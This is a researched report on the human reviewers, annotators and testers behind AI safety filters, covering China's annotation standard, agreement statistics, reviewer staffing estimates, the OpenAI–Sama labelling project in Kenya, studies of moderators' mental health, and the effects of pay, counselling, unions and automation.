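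After a serious incident, staff can find the conversation and check what each filter recorded. They should then be able to see whether a term was missing, a threshold was too high or no category covered the problem. Pinterest does something similar with widely seen violations that keep turning up in its daily samples. Specialists decide whether each one reflects an unclear rule, a new kind of threat or a labelling mistake, and the company then rewrites the policy, changes its enforcement or corrects the labelling model accordingly.

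## What human reviewers do and how many are needed

Pinterest's specialists do one of several jobs that automatic filters leave to people. The table shows what each job might involve for the earlier question about a bleeding cut.

| Job | What the worker might do |
|---|---|
| Labelling examples | Mark the question as harmless, so that a classifier can learn from it |
| Writing safe answers | Explain how to press on the wound and when to see a doctor |
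| Ranking answers | Choose the better of two replies from the model |
| Testing the model | Rephrase the question to see whether the model ever encourages self-harm |
| Judging flagged items | Read the conversation after a filter matches "bleed" and decide whether to lift the block |
| Sampling unflagged items | Check whether a filter was right to let the question through |
| Handling complaints | Reply to a nurse whose account the service suspended |
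| Updating lists | Add an exception for "cut bleed", or stop blocking "bleed" and only record it |

Annotators do most of the labelling, writing and ranking, while reviewers handle flags, samples and complaints from the live service. Both groups may read the same conversation, because companies also use real chats to improve their models. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts for this purpose, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Hundreds of contractors reportedly do this work, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also notes that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting such data must tell users.

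The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to give users a convenient way to opt out of having their input used for training, for example within four clicks. Opting out wouldn't stop a reviewer from reading a conversation that a filter had flagged.

Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models. Schwartz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that Google also uses thousands of "quality raters" to test its search and AI results. Neither figure separates safety work from ordinary quality ratings, so they don't show how many people screen for harm.

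A rating task may have little to do with safety even when the material is unpleasant. Microsoft's contractors compared images from its Copilot assistant, including sexualised pictures of the comic-book character She-Hulk, and judged which best fulfilled the user's prompt, according to The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images*. A rater who thought Copilot shouldn't make such pictures would still help it make better ones, unless the form also included a question about harm.

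### Training and checking annotators

China's State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a separate standard for annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, which took effect on the same day as the main standard for AI services. The standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), distinguishes functional annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to give safer answers.

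Annotators must complete training and pass an exam before they start. The exam covers the law, the annotation rules, the software, data security and how to recognise risky content. They must retrain and take another exam periodically, or when the rules change significantly. Anyone who fails loses permission to work, at least temporarily.

The standard has no pass mark for the exam and no minimum length for the training, so a company could probably comply with a short video and an easy quiz. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, American data workers complain of inadequate training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure. Chinese annotators at a company that followed every rule could have the same complaints.

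The standard divides annotators into four roles:

- labellers, who label the examples or write the answers
- checkers, who review the labellers' work
- arbitrators, who make the final decision when labellers disagree
- supervisors, who spot-check everyone's work and watch for problems such as data leaks

The same person can't be both labeller and checker on one task. A stricter 2024 draft from the Standardization Administration of China barred anyone from holding more than one role in a task. Under the final version, a checker could apparently also arbitrate a dispute over labels they had already approved.

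At least one checker has to approve each safety label. If more than 5% of the labels in a batch fail the safety check, the company must discard the batch. For functional annotation, people only have to check a sample from each batch, but if they find any illegal or "unhealthy" content, the company must discard the whole batch. The standard doesn't specify a batch size, so a company can limit its losses by using small batches.

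Checking every safety label doesn't have to take many people. The standard recommends at least 200 safety examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. One person spending 45 seconds on each would need 77.5 hours, or about 13 days at six hours a day.

The standard also recommends that safety examples make up at least 3% of all annotated data, so larger datasets need more of them. The draft recommended 30% for fine-tuning data, the examples used to adjust a model after its initial training. For a fine-tuning dataset of one million examples, the change cut the recommended number of safety examples from 300,000 to 30,000, and the time to check them from 3,750 hours to 375.

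### What the instructions look like

The Chinese standard includes sample prompts with good and bad answers. In one, a user asks how to download pirated software. The good answer is a refusal that mentions Chinese copyright law and suggests buying the software or using a free legal alternative. The bad answer is a warning about viruses followed by download addresses.

In another prompt, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The good answer explains why the machine is physically impossible, while the bad one describes the design process and wishes the user success. Under the standard, annotators have to write answers that avoid the risk and guide the user in a positive direction, not just refusals.

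None of these safety examples is political, although eight of the 31 risks concern the "socialist core values". Annotators would have to rely on their company's own rules to learn how to answer political prompts, and those rules must include examples of answers to risky prompts. Companies have little reason to publish the rules, and a collection of example answers about Tiananmen Square would be sensitive.

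*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that, from November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm, for an early safety project. About three dozen workers in Kenya formed three teams, which labelled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Junior staff called agents did most of the labelling, and quality analysts checked it.

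A billing document for a separate project on images contains some of OpenAI's codes:

| Code | Content |
|---|---|
| C4 | child sexual abuse |
| C3 | includes bestiality, rape and sexual slavery |
| V3 | graphic detail of death, violence or serious injury |

Categories like these are easy to apply to obvious cases. But one Sama worker had to label an explicit story in which a character clearly didn't consent at first, but a later passage was ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply. If she had to guess, the classifier would have learned from her guess as it did from any other label.

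Instructions can also require annotators to judge things they don't understand. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that contractors rating Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts just because they lacked the expertise. Under new guidelines, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. An annotator without medical training might approve dangerous advice about a wound because it was clearly written.

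### Deciding political and discriminatory cases

Apple's instructions on political subjects became public in 2025, when the news organisation Politico reported on two sets of guidelines for people who rate Apple's AI models. About 200 people did this work at the Barcelona office of TransPerfect, a translation and data company, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. The first set was in use from 2024 to early 2025. Apple issued the second in March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office.

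The new guidelines added diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics that already included LGBTQ+ rights, gun control and disputed territories in general. They dropped the sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". According to MobileSyrup (2025), they still treated discrimination as harmful but now treated DEI as a controversial subject. An annotator would presumably mark down an answer that insults a minority but accept a careful answer about whether companies should have diversity programmes.

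Apple denied that its approach or policy had shifted, but didn't dispute the specific changes. The guidelines on Trump may partly support this denial. They gave annotators more detail on handling answers about him, but 9to5Mac notes that they didn't change how the model should behave.

TransPerfect also denied any change of policy and mentioned more than 70 updates to its guidelines in the previous year, or about one every five days. Labels from before and after an update may follow different rules, so a company that doesn't record which version its annotators used could mistake a change in the rules for a change in the model.

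Some rules on discrimination depend on who used a word first. A rater of Google's models told *The Guardian* in 2025 that the model had previously not been allowed to output racial slurs, but could now repeat one the user had typed, though still not introduce one itself. Raters can only apply such a rule if they see the prompt as well as the answer.

In China, two labellers might disagree about whether a joke harms the national image. An arbitrator then makes the final decision and records it. If the arbitrator rejects the label, the company can send the item back or drop it. Dropping it is quicker. But if the company regularly drops disputed items, its classifier will learn mainly from easy cases and may do badly on such jokes.

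### Measuring agreement

Companies often give the same item to two annotators to see whether they agree. Some agreement will be luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. As with the scores for reclaimed slurs, a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

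Suppose Anna and Ben each label the same 100 prompts.

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Anna: harmless | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 prompts, so p_o is 0.90. Each calls 10% of the prompts harmful, so by chance they would both say "harmful" 1% of the time and both say "harmless" 81% of the time, which makes p_e 0.82. Kappa is therefore

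(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

The 90% agreement comes mostly from prompts that are plainly harmless. The two reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 prompts that at least one of them called harmful. If each had called half the prompts harmful and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.8, so kappa values are hard to compare between collections with different shares of harmful prompts.

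This is also a reason to distrust simple percentages of agreement. The two students in Stranisci and colleagues' audit agreed 85% of the time. They kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences, and two people who each kept that share at random would agree about 80% of the time.

Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high, because both annotators can make the same mistake or use the same chatbot. Cox reported that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. If Anna and Ben both pasted their prompts into one model, they would probably agree almost every time, and the company might mistake that agreement for evidence that its instructions were clear.

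#### Who the annotators are

Reviewers' beliefs, as well as carelessness, can lead them to disagree. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked American annotators about their backgrounds and beliefs and had them rate posts for toxicity. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

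A majority vote doesn't remove this problem. Suppose 60% of one group of annotators would call a post hateful, but only 30% of another group would. If three annotators were chosen at random from the first group, a majority would call it hateful about 65% of the time, compared with about 22% for three from the second group. The vote widens the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 43.

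Hiring a mixed group helps only if the company looks at how its members disagree. People from the same community can disagree too, as they did in the tests on reclaimed slurs. More detailed rules can reduce the influence of annotators' politics, but the people who write the rules also have political views.

### How many reviewers a service needs

The Standardization Administration of China requires providers of live services to have a number of monitoring staff "appropriate to the scale of the service". Under the annotation standard, companies are likewise to base the number of annotators on the amount of data and the needs of the task. Neither rule gives a ratio of staff to users, answers or flags. Assessors have to check whether the number of monitoring staff suits the service, but they have no figure to compare it with. Their interviews with the staff could reveal poor training, but not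 how many more people the company needs.

A company can estimate the number from its flags. In the earlier example of a service with a million answers a day, the filter flagged 10,790 answers, of which 800 were harmful. If a reviewer takes 45 seconds to judge each one, the work takes

10,790 × 45 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 135 hours a day.

With six productive hours per person, this takes about 23 reviewers a day. If they work five days a week and the service runs for seven, the company must employ about 32. The table compares this with the more precise filter from the same example.

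| | 1% of harmless answers flagged | 0.1% of harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 10,790 | 1,799 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 44.5% |
| Hours of review a day | 134.9 | 22.5 |
| Reviewers working each day | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Reviewers employed | 31.5 | 5.2 |
| Review time per harmful answer found | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

The more precise filter needs about five reviewers, while the less precise one needs 32. Both catch the same 800 harmful answers, so the extra work, enough for about 26 people, consists entirely of reading harmless text.

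The number of flags equals the number of harmful answers caught divided by the precision. If precision halves and the filter still catches the same number of harmful answers, the company needs twice as many reviewers. A keyword list's precision therefore largely determines how many people are needed to check its matches.

Even one keyword can affect how many reviewers a company needs. The term in an earlier example matched 2,000 prompts a day, about 1,800 of them harmless. Reviewing those matches would take 25 hours a day, so the company would have to employ nearly six people for that term alone. Adding exceptions for the most common harmless phrases would be much cheaper.

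#### What the sum leaves out

At an ordinary speed, a person can read about 180 words in 45 seconds, which is enough for short answers. Sama workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while the company put the figure at 70. The passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Judging 10,790 items a day would take 43 people at 250 items per shift, or 154 people at 70. The reading speed a company expects therefore matters almost as much as its filter's precision, and it also affects reviewers' health.

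Reviewers make mistakes too, and those mistakes do more damage when the filter is imprecise. Suppose reviewers recognise all 800 harmful answers but wrongly confirm 2% of the flags on harmless ones. With the less precise filter, they would confirm about 200 wrong blocks a day, a fifth of all the blocks they confirmed. With the more precise filter, they would confirm about 20, or 2.4%.

The calculation covers only flagged answers. Finding ten misses in the earlier example required reading 50,000 unflagged items, which would take 625 hours at 45 seconds each. That is about a month's work for five people, as many as it would take to review everything the more precise filter flags. If a language model read the sample first and passed on only 60 items, people could check them in 45 minutes.

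A small team also has trouble covering every hour and language. A week has 168 hours, so five people working 40 hours each average just over one person on duty at a time. A flagged answer in Korean may have to wait until the team's only Korean speaker is back at work. A company with few reviewers will therefore usually have to let the filter block answers automatically and correct the filter's mistakes afterwards.

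The company could instead review a random tenth of the less precise filter's flags, which would take about three people rather than 32. China's standard would allow this because it doesn't require a person to look at every flagged answer. The sample would be large enough to show which keywords cause the most wrong blocks, but reviewers would never see about 9,000 of the harmless answers blocked each day.

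## Pay, contracts and psychological harm

The people who label and review text for AI companies often work for contracted outsourcing firms, which hire them, run the offices and pay their wages. AFP (2025) reported a consultancy's estimate that data labelling was a $3.8 billion market in 2024 and would exceed $17 billion within five years.

The client decides what material it needs and how much it will pay the outsourcing firm per hour of work. The outsourcing firm sets the wages and arranges any counselling, so an annotator who wants less disturbing material has to ask a manager who didn't choose it.

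Managers can also watch the work closely. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, describes consultations in which participants reported live video checks, little tolerance for mistakes, and targets for both volume and accuracy.

*Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025), a brief from the labour rights group Equidem, argues that companies such as Meta and OpenAI outsource work to evade responsibility for it. They may also outsource because wages are lower abroad, or because they need languages their own staff don't speak. Whatever the motive, a complaint about conditions then involves two companies, and each can refer the worker to the other.

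### OpenAI and Sama

The best-documented example is OpenAI's labelling project with Sama in Kenya. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total.

| | Amount per hour |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | $12.50 |
| Junior labeller, after tax | $1.32 to $1.44 |
| Quality analyst, after tax | up to $2 |
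| Sama's own figures for its workers, after tax | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi | $1.52 |

Junior labellers received a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. They could also earn commission for speed and accuracy.

Sama said the $12.50 rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the gap between $12.50 and $1.32 wasn't all profit. The company declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

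By the workers' figures, the lowest-paid labellers earned 20 cents an hour less than the minimum wage for a receptionist. The receptionist's wage may be a pre-tax figure, so the real gap may have been smaller. Closing the 20-cent gap would have taken 1.6% of OpenAI's hourly rate. The contracts would have bought 16,000 hours of work, so the raise would have cost about $3,200 for the whole project, plus tax.

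Some of the text described child sexual abuse, torture, suicide and murder in graphic detail. One man told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. A labeller on $1.32 an hour would have earned between 5 and 8 cents per passage at the workload that workers described, or 17 cents at the lower workload that Sama reported.

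The workers and the companies also disagreed about counselling. All four workers said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that employees could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in a group. Both accounts could be partly true, since workers may have had access to therapists but too little time to see them.

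OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health. Its "previous understanding" was that workers could have individual counselling, could refuse any task without penalty, and would have limited exposure to explicit content. OpenAI had therefore considered suitable protections but seems to have relied on Sama to provide them.

#### The end of the contracts

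In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or 56 cents each, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and hadn't opened them.

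Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Managers told workers that the firm didn't want to expose them to such content again. Four workers said managers also mentioned Perrigo's investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on 14 February. On 17 February, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. A spokesperson later gave another reason, that Sama wanted to focus on labelling data for computer vision, according to an article collected by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records.

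The cancellation protected the workers from the material, but most moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that the workers had objected because the job let them provide for their families. Sama left content moderation in March 2023, which ended a $3.9 million contract with Facebook and about 200 jobs.

#### The petition

In July 2023, former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions* reports that there were four petitioners, though its title wrongly describes the petition as a lawsuit.

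According to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*, they also wanted new laws to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, give outsourced workers more protection and recognise harmful content as an occupational hazard. Recognising the hazard could help workers who never speak to a journalist, because employers would presumably have to manage the risk as they do with dangerous machinery.

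ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the work had been challenging. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, Sama said it no longer worked with OpenAI and couldn't discuss protections for ChatGPT's moderators. Psychological symptoms can outlast a contract, and by then neither company was running the project that the workers blamed for their symptoms.

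### Suing the client

Madung (2023), in *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union*, reported that 184 Facebook moderators in Kenya had sued Meta, Facebook's owner, for unfair dismissal after losing their jobs in January 2023. They alleged that Meta and Sama had cut the jobs in retaliation for an earlier petition about working conditions.

Meta argued that it wasn't based in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre gives this timeline:

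- In March 2023, a court temporarily suspended the dismissals.
- In April 2023, a judge upheld that order and ruled that the court could hear the case.
- In August 2023, the two sides agreed to mediation.
- In September 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya over the dismissals.

The appeal ruling concerned where the moderators could sue, and left open whether Meta had treated them unlawfully. It matters for AI work because an AI company that hires a Kenyan firm could raise the same objections. If courts accepted those objections, workers could sue only the outsourcing firm, which may have less money or have left the business.

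Courts elsewhere have dealt with the health effects of moderation more directly. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) mentions a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to work, and a case that Meta settled after moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. A settlement compensates the people it covers but doesn't establish what other employers must do.

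### How many moderators are unwell

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. The moderators answered ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and other forms of distress. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, and 34% scored high enough to suggest clinical depression.

An earlier anonymous online survey found higher rates of 35% and 48%, but people who felt damaged by their work may have been keener to fill it in. This is less of a problem with the newer study because 80% of the moderators responded. The share of the whole workforce with scores suggesting depression would be 27% if none of the 40 or so who didn't respond had such high scores, and 47% if all of them did.

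Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This is some evidence that the content itself does harm. But the moderators judged for themselves what was distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more content distressing.

#### Compared with whom?

A high rate of depression among moderators doesn't prove that moderation caused it. They may be young, far from home or badly paid, and people in other jobs with the same disadvantages may be depressed too. Most studies have no comparison group to separate the effects of the work from those of these other factors.

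For *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They then studied 19 moderators, all in the Seattle area, alongside a small comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers who didn't expect to see distressing material. Microsoft paid for the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

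The table adds figures from *Systematic review and meta-analysis on the mental health* for emergency call-handlers, from *Protecting the Protectors* for British police and staff who investigate child abuse material, and from *Assessing the psychological wellbeing and resilience of frontline health workers in Uganda* for health workers. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can involve flashbacks, intrusive memories and avoidance of anything that recalls the trauma.

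| Group | Probable depression | Probable PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| 166 international moderators | 48.5% | 25.9% |
| 19 American moderators | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| 26 American labellers and support workers | 30.8% | 15.4% |
| 1,800 Ugandan health workers | 17.5% | 30.3% |
| Emergency call-handlers, several studies combined | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| British child abuse investigators | 27.7% | not compared |

The first four depression figures are the easiest to compare because they use the same questionnaire and threshold. Moderators had the highest rates of probable depression in the table. Their rates of probable PTSD were less unusual, and the Ugandan health workers had a higher rate. The groups differ in age, country and recruitment method, so even the depression figures can only be compared roughly.

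The labellers and support workers are the most important comparison group because they resembled the American moderators in age, education and income. Nearly a third of them also had scores suggesting depression. Gauthier and colleagues compare the moderators with the general population, in which between 2.2% and 10.4% of people have depression in a given year. This comparison makes the effect of moderation look much larger than the one with similar workers does. But the similar workers may not have been typical either, since customer support is itself stressful.

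#### Questionnaires and interviews

Questionnaires can only suggest a disorder, so Gauthier and colleagues had trained clinical interviewers assess everyone in the American sample. Five of the 19 moderators had crossed the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. Eight had crossed the threshold for depression, and the interviewers found a current mood disorder in three. They found neither condition in any of the 26 comparison workers.

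If the job made no difference and three of the 45 people happened to have a mood disorder, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time:

(19 × 18 × 17) ÷ (45 × 44 × 43) ≈ 0.068.

The result therefore suggests harm but could be due to chance. After three months, the difference in mood disorders was no longer significant. The moderators were also more likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives (11 of 19, against 7 of 26). The researchers hadn't assessed anyone before they started moderating, so some of those episodes may have happened before the job. Hazardous drinking was more common among the comparison workers.

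The paper also reports that interviewers rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe on average. This difference is less informative than it seems because the interviewers scored symptoms only for people whose experiences counted as traumatic under the diagnostic rules. By their assessment, this included all 19 moderators but only one comparison worker. The other 25 comparison workers seem to have received a zero automatically.

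#### Assessments for the Kenyan case

Psychological assessments connected with the Kenyan lawsuit produced far higher figures. They reported severe PTSD, anxiety or depression in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, nearly all of those tested. If they all belonged to the group of 184 who sued, at least 76% of that group was ill.

These figures can't be applied to moderators in general. People who sue over an injury are more likely to have one, and losing their jobs could have worsened their symptoms. Some were migrants who faced having to leave Kenya. But it would be unfair to assume that they wanted a diagnosis, since Berhane, a former moderator, described how hard colleagues found it to accept the results of psychological evaluations.

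#### What workers describe

Interviews give a better idea of how the work affects people's lives. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) described moderators with disturbed sleep, tremors and sensitivity to noise, and several who had attempted suicide. Many said they had become numb to images that once horrified them. The reporter was surprised by how many had taken up smoking.

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. It reports PTSD, drug or alcohol dependency, exploitative contracts and punishment for speaking out. The interviews can't establish how common these problems are, because people with serious complaints may be more willing to talk.

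Meta responded that it requires its contractors to provide 24-hour on-site support from trained practitioners, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. A company can check its contracts and ask its suppliers, but workers who fear punishment may not tell its investigators what they told Equidem.

### What is known about AI work

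Spence and DeMarco's survey, Gauthier and colleagues' two samples of moderators and the Kenyan assessments all cover people who moderate online platforms. The healthier comparison group in Gauthier and colleagues' study included data labellers, but those labellers didn't expect to see disturbing material, so their results are weak evidence about annotators who label descriptions of child abuse.

The evidence on that kind of AI work comes from the four accounts from Sama, the data labellers' accounts in Equidem's report, and a few small studies. Annotators often read text, which may be easier for some people than the videos moderators might watch, but the Sama worker's visions came from a written description. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators with a history of trauma had more severe PTSD symptoms if they tended to think in mental images, so a vivid imagination may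 make text harder to forget.

The standard American manual for psychiatric diagnosis counts repeated exposure to details of traumatic events through electronic media as potentially traumatic if it is part of someone's job. An annotator could therefore be diagnosed with PTSD without ever having been in danger.

Model testers, often called red-teamers, try to make a model produce harmful answers, so they have to invent abuse as well as read it. Sachin R. and Williams (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, compare this with acting and suggest borrowing protective habits from actors, therapists and conflict photographers. The comparison is plausible, but the paper doesn't test these measures.

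In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, testers said their employers didn't acknowledge the psychological toll of the work. One said that women had gradually taken over all the testing for AI pornography at their workplace. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that there is limited research on testers' mental health, including whether worse content does more harm.

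AI companies therefore have good reason to take precautions, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many annotators or testers the work has made ill, as a percentage. A useful study would assess new annotators before they start and follow them alongside colleagues who label harmless text.

### Do the protections work?

#### Blurred and grey images

Facebook lets moderators blur images or turn them grey. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested whether this helps. They showed 309 people 32 images, most of them disturbing, and asked which ones broke Facebook's rules. They randomly assigned each person to see the images blurred, grey or unchanged.

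The participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Blurring and greying made no significant difference to these memories, or to mood or anxiety.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose the format themselves. Only 30% chose blurred or grey images, and about half of the others wanted the originals so they could judge accurately. Many people who chose altered images believed this had softened the impact, but their mood and anxiety worsened as much as everyone else's. A company that only asked its moderators whether they liked the tool might wrongly conclude that it worked.

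The researchers suspect that people imagined the missing details. Participants who saw blurred images in the first experiment reported putting a lot of effort into imagining them.

The experiments lasted about half an hour and few participants had ever worked as moderators, so the tools may still help over months of real work. Earlier studies had mixed results. In one, 76 moderators reported more positive feelings after two weeks of viewing images in greyscale, while 37 others reported fewer after two weeks of viewing blurred images. Neither treatment reduced negative feelings. In another experiment, people who could adjust the blur with a slider ended in a better mood than those who saw the original images.

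None of this helps an annotator who labels text, because a blurred paragraph is unreadable.

#### Shorter exposure

Spence and DeMarco's survey linked daily exposure to distress, which supports giving moderators days without disturbing material. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between symptoms and the hours per day that moderators spent on such material. But most of their moderators spent about four hours or less, possibly because employers already limited exposure, so the study would have had trouble detecting the effect of much longer hours.

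Neither study introduced a limit to test its effect. Gauthier and colleagues call for such research, including studies of what happens when a company changes its rules.

Limiting workload also costs more than a modest pay rise. At OpenAI's rate of $12.50 an hour, cutting a worker's load from 150 passages per nine-hour shift to 70 would raise the client's cost per label from 75 cents to $1.61. This may be why high targets are common even at firms that offer counselling.

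#### Counselling and training

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (distress from exposure to other people's trauma), but their general distress and wellbeing weren't significantly different. About 61% of all the moderators said the services made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought they improved their mental health.

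Moderators who worried about confidentiality were much more distressed, whether or not they used the services. Someone who thinks a counsellor might report to their boss has good reason to keep quiet. The survey can't show that independent counsellors would solve this, but a company could fairly easily try using them.

In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, through its resilience programme. During paid working time, the moderators attended sessions on subjects such as calming the nervous system. Attendance was 80% to 90%. The average score for secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, while burnout rose slightly.

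The researchers, who worked for TaskUs, suggested that the programme had protected people. The study had no comparison group, so the scores might have been just as stable without the programme. The firm also screens applicants for psychological resilience, which would make its moderators healthier than average from the start.

Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the third survey. The mean stress score at the start, calculated from the published averages, was 20.2 for those 131 and about 21.8 for the other 180. Some of the 180 had joined too recently to be due a third survey, but others may have left because the work upset them.

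Savio and colleagues argue that denying the programme to a control group would be unethical. They suggest comparing different programmes, which would avoid leaving anyone without support. Alternatively, a firm that can't train everyone at once could decide by lottery who starts first, and compare the groups until the second one begins.

#### Better pay

Defenders of this work often argue that it pays better than the alternatives nearby. Sama has claimed to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty, and its workers' dismay at losing the OpenAI project suggests that they valued the income. The work may even suit some people. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in customer support said that moving to moderation had improved their wellbeing.

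This is a good argument against simply cancelling contracts, as Sama did, but a weaker one against raising pay. If Sama had doubled the $1.32 wage and passed on the whole cost, OpenAI's price would have risen by about 11%, before any extra tax. OpenAI might then have bought slightly less labelling, but it probably would not have abandoned the project. The claim that the job paid unusually well is also doubtful, because by the workers' own figures the legal minimum for a receptionist was higher than the job's lowest wage.

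Higher pay probably wouldn't prevent psychological harm by itself, though it does make it easier for moderators to save money and leave. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, most of the American moderators earned at least $90,000 a year and most of the international ones earned $30,000 or less, yet the two groups had similar rates of probable PTSD and depression. The comparison is limited because the American group was very small and the cost of living differs between countries.

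#### Permission to talk

Outsourcing firms often make workers sign confidentiality agreements. These have a legitimate purpose, since a reviewer may read users' private conversations, but Equidem reports that they also keep workers silent about their working conditions. Researchers who held focus groups with moderators in Germany and Portugal made a similar complaint, according to an article collected by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. They added that some moderators depend on work visas, which makes speaking out riskier.

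Keeping quiet about the job may also harm moderators' health. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with more people had fewer symptoms of depression. Depression could also be the cause of the silence, since depressed people often withdraw from their friends. Even so, a confidentiality agreement could protect users' names and messages while expressly allowing workers to describe their duties and symptoms to a partner, a doctor or a union.

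#### Unions

Madung reported that 200 moderators met in Nairobi in May 2023 and formed a union. They worked for firms serving Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT. Moderators' unions formed a global alliance in 2025. In its report, Equidem accuses companies of trying to break up unions. None of the health studies compared workplaces with and without a union, so any effect of unions on workers' health is unknown.

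A union can bargain with an outsourcing firm over targets, breaks and access to counselling. It has less influence over the price the client pays, which limits what the firm can offer. The client can also move its contract to another country if the union's demands become expensive. An international alliance could make moving less attractive by asking for the same minimum conditions in Kenya, Colombia and the Philippines, if it has enough members in each.

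## Automation and the demand for reviewers

Companies can also cut the cost of reviewers by automating their work. Since 2025, TikTok, Meta and their contractors have cut thousands of moderation jobs while expanding their use of AI. Models took over some of the work, but some went to cheaper workers abroad, and people still have to supply the models with examples and check their results. Most of the evidence is about social media companies, because AI companies seldom publish how many reviewers they have.

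### TikTok's moderators

In summer 2025, TikTok dismissed 300 moderation staff in the Netherlands, 150 in Germany and 300 in London, according to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026). Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) gives a higher figure for London, with more than 400 jobs at risk, and mentions layoffs at the German head office in Berlin.

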